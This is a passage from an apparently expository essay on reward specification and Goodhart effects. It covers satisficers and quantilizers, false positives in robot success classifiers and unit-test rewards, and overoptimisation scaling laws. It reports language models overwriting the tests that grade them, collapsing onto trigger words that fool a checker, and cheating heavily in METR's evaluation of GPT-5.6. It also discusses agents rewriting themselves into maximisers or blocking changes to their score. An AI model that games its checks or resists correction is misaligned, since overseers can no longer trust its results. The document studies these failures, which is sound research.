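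Another approach is to put the limit on the probability itself. A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility is above some threshold, such as a 0.95 chance of a pink car. Arbital notes that this permits mild plans but doesn't exclude extreme ones, since a plan with a 0.99999999 chance also passes. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* argues that a satisficer able to modify itself can easily reach its threshold by becoming a maximiser.

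Several readers objected that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change. The author replied that it has no reason not to, since both options are good enough, so its behaviour depends on how it breaks ties. Another reader gave a case where a satisficer does have a reason. Sally wants an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, which she can refuse and take 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9 and average 8.5, while as a maximiser she would take the 10 and average 9, so she can reach her target only by rewriting herself as a maximiser. An agent that chose its whole strategy in advance could plan to refuse the 9 without rewriting itself, but it would then be acting as a maximiser.

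Where a designer puts the cap also matters. A satisficer that wants an expected total of 9 paperclips would accept a 10^−100 chance of 10^101 paperclips, because the expected total is 10. One reader proposed counting at most 9 paperclips in each outcome before taking the average. Such an agent would turn down the gamble and make 9 paperclips. But it would still maximise an expected value, so it would keep trying to become more certain that it had made them, much like an agent with a yes-or-no goal.

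Another suggestion was an agent that works until it meets a criterion and then stops. This seems closest to what people mean by "enough", but the designer has to define stopping, because the agent might have built another machine that carries on after it has finished. The essay's author had also tried to design an agent that must keep its expected utility above the threshold in future. He or she concluded that the agent would blind itself or switch itself off once it reached the threshold, because new information could then never lower the estimate.

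Penalising the agent for effort gives it a reason to stop. If a tidy room earns a reward of 1 and the penalty for locking the door is more than 0.0099, the robot leaves the door open. But the reward is now graded, and the penalty has to cover every kind of extreme measure, including ones the designer hasn't thought of.

A quantilizer doesn't need a list of extreme measures to avoid, because it limits how much more probable any action becomes. MIRI argues that it would also be less likely than a satisficer to hand its decisions to a maximiser, provided that doing so is very unusual under the base distribution. Arbital considers this the most important idea in the design. *Embedded Agency* is more doubtful, arguing that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds new agents. Both views seem right, because the protection comes from the base distribution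 and not from the quantilizer's goals. Programmers write maximising code every day, so handing decisions to a maximiser might not be unusual at all under a base distribution drawn from what programmers do.

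## False positives in trained systems

The limit on how common a hidden Y can become assumes that training finds the best policy. Real training runs may not, so only experiments can show what false positives do in practice. Roboticists were dealing with false positives by 2019.

### Robots that fooled a success classifier

A robot with a camera cannot directly measure whether it has put a book on a shelf. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) used yes-or-no labels to train a classifier to recognise pictures of success, then used the logarithm of its probability of success as a graded reward. They explain that such a classifier is reliable only for pictures similar to those in its training set, while the policy is trained to reach whatever the classifier rates highly. The policy therefore moves into positions that nobody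 photographed, and the classifier mistakenly gives some of these a high probability of success. A set of failure pictures would prevent this only if it covered everything the robot could ever see.

Singh and colleagues had the robot ask the user instead. At regular intervals, it showed the user the picture that the classifier had rated most likely to be a success since the last question, and the user said whether it was one. Asking about the cases where the classifier was least certain, the usual choice in active learning, worked poorly. The aim was to remove false positives rather than to classify every picture correctly, and only a highly rated picture can be a false positive that attracts the policy. In terms of the one-sided bound, the robot asked about the outcomes where overrating does damage.

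Each run on a real robot used answers about 25 to 75 pictures out of tens of thousands. With one to four hours of practice, the robots learned to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over an object and place a book on a shelf.

Their full system, like the ones Robohub describes, also treated the states the robot had visited as failures, without asking anyone whether they were. Stanford's *Learning Rewards*, a set of lecture slides, explains why this makes a classifier harder to exploit. When the policy finds a state that fools the classifier, it goes back there often, so the state appears many times among the failures and the classifier learns to reject it.

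The drawback is that some visited states are real successes, and there are more of them as the policy improves. Balanced training batches limit the harm. Suppose half of each batch consists of the user's examples of success and half of visited states. Let d₁(x) be the share of the first half that consists of state x, and d₂(x) the share of the second half. The classifier with the lowest cross-entropy gives x a probability of success of

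d₁(x) / (d₁(x) + d₂(x)).

A state that fools the classifier without being a success never appears among the user's examples, so the success probability the classifier gives it falls to 0. If the policy always succeeds, and in the same variety of ways as the examples, then every success gets 0.5 when training uses equal numbers of examples and visited states. With nine visited states for each example, the same successes would get only 0.1.

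The slides' claim that the classifier then can't be exploited is true only of states the policy has already visited, since a new state that fools it still earns reward until the next update. This kind of training can also be unstable, according to the slides. In a robot experiment by Sharma, Ahmed, Ahmad and Finn that the slides describe, a policy trained this way succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 26% for direct imitation of the same 50 demonstrations. This is evidence that the method works, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the added failures.

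Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, compared the effects of false positives and false negatives on a robot arm learning to move its tip close to a target point. In some runs they turned negative rewards into positive ones with a fixed probability, and in others they turned positive rewards into negative ones. The arm learned the task even with a very high false negative rate, but its performance dropped sharply as the false positive rate rose.

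These errors were random, so the arm could not have learned to cause them. The difference probably arises because success is rare early in training. If the arm is on target in one step out of a hundred, a false positive rate of 10% produces about ten false rewards for every true one. With a false negative rate of 90%, most successes go unrewarded, but every reward the arm receives is correct.

Lin and colleagues then removed false positives by rewarding the robot only when its camera image exactly matched an image of the goal. Two camera images are almost never identical, so almost no attempt earns this reward. To get positive rewards, they went back over past attempts and treated the place the robot had reached as the goal. On tasks that included pushing a rope into a given shape, they report results comparable to those of a reward calculated from the objects' true positions. The method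 requires swapping one goal for another afterwards, which is possible for the position of a rope but not for most of what people want.

### A test suite with holes

Developers train language models to program by running the models' code against unit tests, which call the code with chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A program gets a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. A few tests can't cover every input, so some wrong programs pass every time they're tested.

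Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how these holes affect training. The study used MBPP, a public set of short Python exercises with about three tests each, and an extended version with about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise. Both arms trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 exercises for 400 steps, with five repetitions. One arm rewarded programs that passed the original tests, and the other rewarded programs that passed the extended tests. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the analysis before the data existed.

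About 15% of the programs that the original tests rewarded in the first arm failed the extended tests. Zhang classified all 2,821 of these failing programs under written rules and found that 1,342, or 48%, were truly wrong (95% interval: 36% to 61%). The interval is wide because the errors cluster in a few exercises. Truly wrong programs therefore made up about 7% of the rewarded programs. Many of the other programs failed because the extended tests were faulty. In one exercise, programs had to find the length of the longest run of capital letters in a text. The correct answer for "Aaa" is 1, but the extended tests had 0 as the answer, so they rejected correct programs.

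These false rewards had little measurable effect on what the model learned. On 292 exercises outside its training set, the arm with the extended tests finished 0.2 percentage points ahead, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. However, training improved each arm by less than 3 points on these exercises, so there wasn't much room for a difference. The clearest effect was on the reward, which was 8.4 points higher under the original tests.

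Zhang concludes that training selected errors the model was already making and did not teach it to exploit the tests. False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, compared with 15.3% for the model's own samples before training. Across three models, Zhang also found that the untrained models already produced the characteristic wrong outputs that passed through the largest holes in the tests. For the largest hole, all 55 truly wrong programs were different from one another, whereas a policy that had discovered a trick would probably repeat it.

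The best policy for a yes-or-no reward behaves in the same way, because it leaves the relative odds of accepted outputs unchanged. Zhang's runs had no KL penalty to keep them close to that policy, but the training method had a similar effect. It draws eight programs for each exercise and compares each program's reward with the group's average, so it reinforces a wrong program that passes exactly as much as a correct one. Training did favour wrong programs in groups where every passing program was a false positive, which made up about 12% of the groups where any program passed.

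The main results held for two other small models. Zhang also did twelve new training runs of 800 steps and found no growth in the false positive share, although for one of the two models a rise of about four points would have gone unnoticed 63% of the time. The evidence about selection is exploratory and comes from models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters working on very short programs.

### Errors with a trigger

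In Zhang's study, no single trick worked on every exercise. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested what happens when one does. They trained two language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which an exact checker exists, and deliberately added errors to the checker. Some errors were random, and others were systematic, meaning they depended on a property of the output, such as a particular word. The table gives the percentage of new sums that each model got right after training. Before training, the models got 20.6% and 16.2% right.

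| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of the correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
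| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Learning stopped early because the checker accepted near misses. Within about 50 steps, it was accepting almost every answer. The model learns by comparing rewards within a group of answers, so it learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same reward.

The two trigger words had very different effects because they came with different behaviour. A model that opened with "Certainly" went on to do the sum, usually correctly. When a model wrote "python", it produced something resembling a computer program and then made up the program's output, so rewarding "python" rewarded not doing the arithmetic.

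Egashira and colleagues checked this explanation with dozens of other short phrases. When the trigger was "reason step by", OLMo learned to repeat the question endlessly and finished with 2% of its answers correct, compared with a near-normal 89% for "let me verify". Answers containing either phrase were initially worse than average by about the same amount. But "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of outputs before training, while "let me verify" appeared in only 5.9% and disappeared before the false reward could reinforce it.

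A checker's error rate before training is a poor guide to how much its errors will harm the trained model. Egashira and colleagues took a checker that accepted near misses and made it stricter, so that the only near misses it accepted were those above the correct answer, or only those below. This removed half of the errors but made the results worse, probably because the reward now pushed the model's answers in one direction.

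False negatives were much less harmful, even in an extreme case. One checker rejected every English answer, which at first meant nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic as usual. OLMo filled its answers with repeated English words that confused the language detector, and also improved.

Using the exact checker on one step in ten was enough to get past the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on one step in two. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and combined it with correct reasoning.

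### When a policy can exploit an error

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty checkers and concludes that the damage depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the errors.

The mathematics for random errors is short. Let u be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the checker accepts wrong answers with probability α and rejects correct ones with probability f, whatever the answers look like, the average reward for an answer is

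α + (1 − α − f)·u.

Comparing answers within a group cancels the constant α and leaves the true difference between correct and wrong answers, multiplied by J = 1 − α − f. In theory, the model learns more slowly when J is small, learns nothing when J is 0, and gets worse when J is negative. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which makes J equal to 0.2, and a Qwen model still improved from 5% to 72% on a set of mathematics problems. It reached 76% with correct rewards and learned nothing when they reversed half of the rewards.

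How well training tolerates random errors also depends on factors that J leaves out. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed only 30% of the rewards, which gives a J of 0.4. Plesner and colleagues found that reversing up to 15% of the rewards one whole group at a time lowered scores by less than 2 points, while reversing 10% one answer at a time lowered them by 3 to 5. Gupta and Joshi report drops of 0.2 to 31 points in fixed-length runs with a KL penalty, where a model that learns slowly may never catch up.

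Some of the apparent tolerance may be specific to one family of models. Random rewards, with a J of 0, raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21 points on a standard benchmark, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Other model families improved little or got worse, and researchers disagree about the cause. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

Systematic false positives are more dangerous because a policy can learn to trigger them. This happens most easily when the checker is a language model. Zhao and colleagues used a language model as the judge, and it tended to accept stock phrases that introduce an argument. As a result, 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another set of ten runs on mathematics problems, five collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

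Training can reward a trigger only if the policy sometimes produces it. Egashira and colleagues repeated their experiment with a model that already knew how to follow instructions. It never wrote the trigger, "python", so the faulty checker did not harm it. Khalifa and colleagues let models overwrite the tests used to grade them. With reinforcement learning alone, two of eight models did so. They then trained six models to imitate worked solutions, 1.2% of which contained the trick. Two of the six began to use it within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. The worked solutions had introduced the trick into the base policy, and the reward then made it common.

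Gupta and Joshi's condition also limits what anyone can infer from small models, because a stronger policy trained on the same reward may produce triggers that a weaker one could not.

### Two cases from evaluation

Evaluations of stronger systems depend on checks with similar faults, although nobody in the following two cases was training on the verdicts. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. Its measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. (OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication.)

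METR's estimate of GPT-5.6's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it counted the model's cheating. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. R&D World adds that excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and that METR considered none of the figures robust. A training reward that counted the same attempts as successes would have rewarded the model each time it cheated.

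The other case is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs where tests decide whether a repair works. Gupta and Joshi report an audit by Rajan in which an automated attacker looked for repairs that were known to be wrong but still passed. It found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks, and for 18.4% when it had only one attempt. Adding tests to remove these false positives can produce false negatives instead, as with the capital letters in Zhang's study. When a language model wrote the additional tests, 62% were defective and rejected the correct repair.

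### Human values have no answer key

Researchers could count false positives in these studies because they could compare the checker with something better, such as an exact sum, a larger set of tests or a person looking at a photograph. Most of what people want has no such standard. A developer who saw only the reward in the "python" runs would have thought the model was improving, although it could no longer add. Even for short programs, Zhang needed four versions of the rules to decide which rewarded programs were wrong, and the estimate fell from 69% to 48% over those versions.

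A reward for human values would also need a learned judge instead of a fixed rule, and such judges tend to make the more harmful error, which is accepting what they should reject. Gupta and Joshi report that on one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16% of correct answers and accepted 34% of wrong ones.

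The closest evidence comes from medicine, where a judge marks answers against a checklist. Among the checklist items for which the policy newly got credit, training with a weak judge raised the share credited wrongly from 39% to 65%. A strong judge prevented this rise, but judges who did not use the checklist still preferred the untrained model's answers 78% of the time. The checklist left out things that mattered, and as with Hibbard's choice of smiles, more accurate marking can't fix that.

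The experiments support being cautious about what a classifier accepts. False negatives usually did little harm, both for a robot arm and for language models, which agrees with the one-sided bound. The experiments also suggest focusing limited human review on the outputs that the classifier rates highest, as Singh and colleagues did, because a low error rate on a random sample doesn't rule out a trigger.

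None of this helps against a hidden Y. Both of Zhang's test suites check only what a program returns, so a program with a phone transmitter would have counted as correct if its answers were right.

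## What an optimiser does with a graded reward

A wrong program that passes a test suite earns the same reward as a correct one. Under a graded reward, a bad output can score higher than every good one, and the harder a system searches for high scores, the more likely it is to find that output. To see when this happens, write the learned reward of an output as

r = u + e,

where u is the intended value and e is the error. An output can score highly because it is good or because its error is large. Which of these is more common among the highest scores depends on how rare very large errors are, and on whether they occur mostly in bad outputs.

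### Errors that are independent of value

Suppose that u and e are independent across the base policy's outputs, and that both follow a normal distribution with mean 0. Let σᵤ² and σₑ² be their variances. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove that outputs with a score of t then have an average intended value of

t·σᵤ² / (σᵤ² + σₑ²).

If the true value and the error have equal variance, an output that scores 4 has a true value of 2 on average, and the other half of its score is error. An output that scores 6 has a true value of 3 on average, so searching for higher scores still produces better outputs.

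We can plot each output as a point, with its intended value on the horizontal axis and its error on the vertical axis. If both variances are 1, the points form a round cloud that is densest in the middle. All outputs with a score of 4 lie on a diagonal line through (4, 0) and (0, 4). The line comes closest to the middle of the cloud at (2, 2), and most of the outputs on it are near there. Outputs near (2, 2) are about 55 times as common as outputs near (0, 4), because two fairly unusual numbers are much more likely than one extremely unusual number.

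The picture changes if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve as they grow. Under Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, for example, doubling a large error makes it only about 16 times as rare. With this distribution, the cloud has long spikes above and below its middle, made up of outputs with ordinary value and huge errors. The diagonal line for a score of 10 crosses the upper spike near (0, 10), where outputs are about 20,000 times as common as near (5, 5).

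The table compares these errors with normal errors of the same variance, which is 3. The intended value has a variance of 1.

| Score | Average intended value with normal errors | Average intended value with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 0.2 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the average value never gets much above 1 and then falls back towards 0. Since 0 is the average for all outputs, even an extreme search does no worse than picking an output at random. A developer who had only seen scores up to 4 would have preferred the heavy-tailed errors.

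The effect of optimising a graded reward depends on how heavy the tail of the error is compared with that of the intended value. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises results for several families of distributions in which optimisation remains useful when the intended value has the heavier tail. If a few outputs really are enormously better than the rest, a very high score is good evidence that a system has found one of them.

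### Catastrophic Goodhart

A KL penalty keeps the policy close to the base policy, where the reward model should be most accurate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the penalty may not help when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Some policies can then get arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy and almost no gain in intended value.

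The construction makes very high scores more common, though still rare. Suppose a share 1/t³ of the base policy's outputs score above t, for every large t. A new policy raises that share to 10/t and otherwise keeps the outputs' relative probabilities the same. The extra outputs each score more than t, so together they add at least about 10 to the average reward, whatever t is. With t at 1,000, the share rises from one in a billion to one in a hundred, and the KL divergence from the base policy is about 0.15. With t at a million, the new share is one in 100,000 and the divergence is about 0.0003. Replacing the 10 with a larger number gives a higher reward, and a large enough t makes the divergence small again.

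This isn't possible with exponential tails. If the share of outputs above t is exp(−t), the same change requires a divergence of about 10 however large t is, because high-scoring outputs are so rare that making them more common increases the divergence substantially.

The result requires the learned reward to be heavy-tailed under the base policy, with a finite average. The intended value must be light-tailed, so that a tiny change in the policy can't change its average much. The learned reward's errors don't have to be independent of the intended value. Kwa and colleagues prove the result for systems such as language models, where the reward depends only on the finished text.

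The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence both grow during training, so the intended value might rise too. They worry more about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target. Once the average reward is very high, making the policy's rare exploits more extreme can raise it more than improving the ordinary answers.

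They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (word fragments) and 16,000 sequences written by a chatbot. The scores looked roughly normal, except for one ambiguous result on random tokens. In a separate search for high-scoring sequences, they found text so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a divergence of about 13 while raising the average reward by less than 0.03. This suggests that errors in these models are light-tailed, although the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

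If a reward can only be 0 or 1, its average can never exceed 1, and it can rise only slightly while the policy stays close to the base policy. Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 to √(KL/2), so at a KL divergence of 0.0003 the average reward can rise by at most about 0.012. Developers can get the same protection for a graded score by squashing it into a fixed range. At larger divergences, though, every output that earns a 1 could still be a false positive.

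Another option is to keep the score unbounded and change the penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability. The order-2 Rényi divergence averages the ratio first and then takes the logarithm, so a few enormous ratios can dominate it. In the example where t is a million, the high-scoring outputs become ten trillion times as probable, and the KL divergence is 0.0003 while the Rényi divergence is about 18.

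Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on Rényi divergence also limits the reward for a broad family of heavy-tailed distributions. Best-of-N is safer than the constructed policies for a similar reason, since it can't make any output more than N times as probable. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the reward model, stronger Rényi penalties kept the learned reward closer to the true one than KL penalties did.

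### Errors that depend on value

Light-tailed errors are not enough if the errors depend on the intended value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the intended value is normally distributed with a variance of 1, and the score equals that value for every output worth more than 1 or less than −1. For the mediocre outputs in between, the score has a normal error with a mean of 0 and a variance of 4. The errors average 0 at every level of value, and none is heavy-tailed. But almost all very high scores come from mediocre outputs with large positive errors, so searching for a score of 10 or 20 produces something worth at most about 1.

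Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied dependence more generally. If value and error are jointly normal with covariance c, the average value at a score of t is

t·(σᵤ² + c) / (σᵤ² + σₑ² + 2c).

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the value varies more than the error, so the fraction is positive and a higher score means more value. Without that assumption, the fraction can be negative. For example, if the value has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4 and their covariance is −1.5, an output that scores 4 has an average value of −1. Developers could notice this before training, because score and value would also be negatively correlated among ordinary outputs.

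The danger is harder to notice when the relation between score and value changes at the highest scores. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second example, the error is heavy-tailed and the largest errors coincide with the lowest values. The intended value averages 1 over all outputs and can't go below 0. As the minimum accepted score rises, the average value of accepted outputs eventually falls towards 0. Making the tail of the error lighter speeds up the fall in this example, so tail weight alone doesn't determine how much harm optimisation does.

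*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example with only three possible outputs. Their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the base policy produces the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. The learned reward is 60% true value and 40% a misleading feature. Suppose only the third output has that feature, so that the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty then gives these results:

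| Penalty β | Share of third output | Average reward | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first, training mostly replaces the second output with the first, and the value rises. After that, little is left to gain except by replacing the first output with the third.

If a classifier accepted every output with a score of at least 0.5 and gave it a reward of 1, the first and third outputs would keep their original odds relative to each other. As β approached zero, the third would make up only 4% of the policy's outputs, and the average value would be 0.88. This result depends on the threshold, since a classifier that accepted only scores above 0.6 would accept only the third output.

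### Attributes left out of the score

Leaving something out of a score can produce errors that grow as the score rises. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that people care about, such as a website's advertising revenue and its users' well-being, and a score that depends on only some of them.

They assume that people always want more of each attribute, but that all the attributes compete for limited resources and each has a lowest possible level. The score rises with every attribute it includes, and the system eventually raises the score as far as possible. If the system settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is then at its lowest level. Otherwise, the system could lower an omitted attribute a little, use the freed resources to raise an included one, and get a higher score.

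Suppose a robot divides ten hours a day between tidying the house and looking after the garden. With x hours of tidying and y hours of gardening, the intended value is √x + √y, but the score counts only tidying. The robot starts with one hour of tidying and nine of gardening, for a value of 4. As it moves time to tidying, the value rises to a maximum of about 4.47 at five hours each. The score keeps rising after that, so the robot continues until it spends all ten hours tidying, and the value falls to 3.16. If the intended value were log x + log y, the loss would grow without limit as gardening time approached zero.

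Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under a further condition, optimising any incomplete score eventually pushes people's welfare below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. The condition is roughly that changing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. It typically holds when each attribute becomes less valuable, or harder to increase, the more of it people already have.

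The assumption that everything competes for resources is strong. If the score omitted the colour of the garden gate, the robot would gain nothing by repainting it. The vase in the earlier example didn't compete with tidiness for a resource either, but the tidiest plans happened to break it. Competition is more likely when a system controls much of what people need, such as time, money or land.

A yes-or-no reward removes part of the incentive. If the robot earned a reward of 1 for at least five hours of tidying, it would have no reason to take the remaining five hours from the garden, but also no reason to leave them there.

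### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in language models. Human judgments were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised answers for a smaller model's scores and used the gold model to score the results.

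The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score, measured from its starting level:

best-of-N: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

α measures how quickly the gold score rises, and β measures how strongly it bends down (this β is not the size of a KL penalty). Their values depend on the method and the reward model. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for N up to 60,000.

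Larger reward models had a smaller β, so developers could optimise a policy against them further before the gold score fell. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. More surprisingly, a policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it performed better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

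Independent normal errors can't explain these curves, because under such errors the gold score would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Kwa and colleagues also suspect that the errors depend on value, since the reward models they tested appeared to have light tails.

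Overoptimisation was still common in 2026. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. Overoptimisation also affects direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. With such methods, quality can begin to fall during the first pass through the training data. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

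In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model experiment on a larger scale to find out how far developers can optimise with a given amount of data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they measured the highest gold score that best-of-N reached with up to 8,192 answers per question.

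In their theory, the most that anyone can gain from M comparisons at a KL divergence of K grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and in this model they contain no information about any others. If the values of n answers are independent and normal, the best is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average. M comparisons therefore limit the gain as a pool of 2M candidates would. Letting K grow well beyond log M can't raise this limit, and optimising that far against an imperfect reward model risks lowering the true reward.

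Extra data therefore brings slow improvement. Taken literally, the formula implies that 500 times as many comparisons would raise the possible gain by only about 40%. A curve based on √log M closely fitted the measured peaks, even when random noise had reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on log M fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than its slow growth. Aouad and colleagues used neither human judges nor full reinforcement learning, and they list both as future work.

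### Does the score have to be exact?

A participant in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* argued that enough examples would let developers confine the learned values to a region where every remaining difference is harmless, so they need not hit a single point in the space of possible values. The participant would not mind if a system valued happy people running as computer emulations as much as happy biological people, but would be horrified if it were satisfied with people who acted happy and felt nothing. Kwa and colleagues similarly hope that reward models might have errors unrelated to what people care about, so that exploiting them does no harm. Nobody has shown how to train such a model, and in practice developers rely on limiting the damage.

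A developer can keep most of the benefit of an imperfect reward by stopping optimisation early, near the point where the gold score peaks in Gao and colleagues' experiments. In those experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. Marklund and colleagues proved that limiting a system's abilities can also make an imperfect reward useful. All these methods require someone to know where to stop. Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they had the gold model, while most developers have only occasional human checks. Using a KL penalty also means assuming that errors are not heavy-tailed, and *PIRA* (2025) notes that such constraints often leave some of a model's potential unused.

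An ensemble can apply the lowest-score rule described earlier to several reward models, but this fails if they all overrate the same output. That can happen when the models were trained on the same comparisons and share a mistake, such as scoring apologies too highly. *PIRA* describes the protection from ensembles as partial. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead treats the learned reward as a guess and looks for a policy that does reasonably well under all the rewards near it. This approach requires the true reward to be near the learned one.

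Developers can reduce the reward model's errors by pausing training, asking people to judge the policy's latest outputs, and fitting a new reward model with these fresh labels. Under the second formula of Gao and colleagues, dividing the same total distance d into k rounds adds βd log k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two therefore adds as much as going from two to four. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances covered in each round sum to d. The survey reports a similar pattern in experiments by Wolf and colleagues, where retraining slowed overoptimisation but each round helped less than the one before.

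Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model also supports updating the score. In the garden example, people could reward tidying until the robot reached five hours of each task, and then change the score. This works only if they know which attributes currently matter most and can act before the robot goes too far. The robot must also not waste resources or prevent them from changing its score. If it might destroy a lot of gardening time for a tiny gain in tidiness, the safest choice in the model is to switch it off immediately. Another remedy in the paper is to have the robot leave every omitted attribute unchanged, but this requires it to recognise attributes that nobody has listed.

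More labels don't correct consistent errors in people's ratings. The gold-model experiments don't cover this problem because they define the gold model's judgment as correct. The other participant in the dialogue described a day at a theme park where queuing took up 95% of the time but only about 30% of the memory. A reward model fitted to visitors' ratings at the end of the day would give too little weight to the queues, and ratings from a million more visitors would make its estimates more certain without correcting this error.

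## Probabilities, comparisons and bounded scores: forms between the two

Developers can use forms between a strict verdict and an unlimited score. They can use a classifier's probability, which is a number between 0 and 1, train a score on choices between pairs of answers, or put a ceiling on a score. In an online argument about Hibbard's proposal, one participant wrote that nobody knows how to use a classifier as the reward or utility function of a powerful AI system. (A utility function assigns every outcome a number for how good it is.) Another replied that classifiers and utility functions are hardly different, because a utility function turns an input into a real number and a classifier with k classes turns it into one of k categories, which amounts to a number rounded to log k bits.

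### Classifiers with many classes

The reply is right about ordered classes. Suppose a classifier sorts the tidying robot's plans into k equal bins between −11 and 8, the lowest and highest intended values in the vase example, and the reward is the midpoint of the bin. If every plan is in the right bin, the reward is wrong by at most half a bin's width in either direction. By the one-sided bound, the robot then loses at most one bin's width, 19/k, which is 9.5 for two bins, 1.7 for eleven and 0.019 for a thousand.

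Unordered classes, such as "smile", "cat" and "car", give a reward only after someone has decided what each is worth. Developers must also decide how to set the reward when the classifier is unsure. For example, with two bins whose midpoints are 3.25 and −6.25, suppose the classifier gives a plan a probability of 0.6 of being in the upper bin. The reward is 3.25 if developers use the midpoint of the more likely bin, and −0.55 if they use the probability-weighted average of both midpoints.

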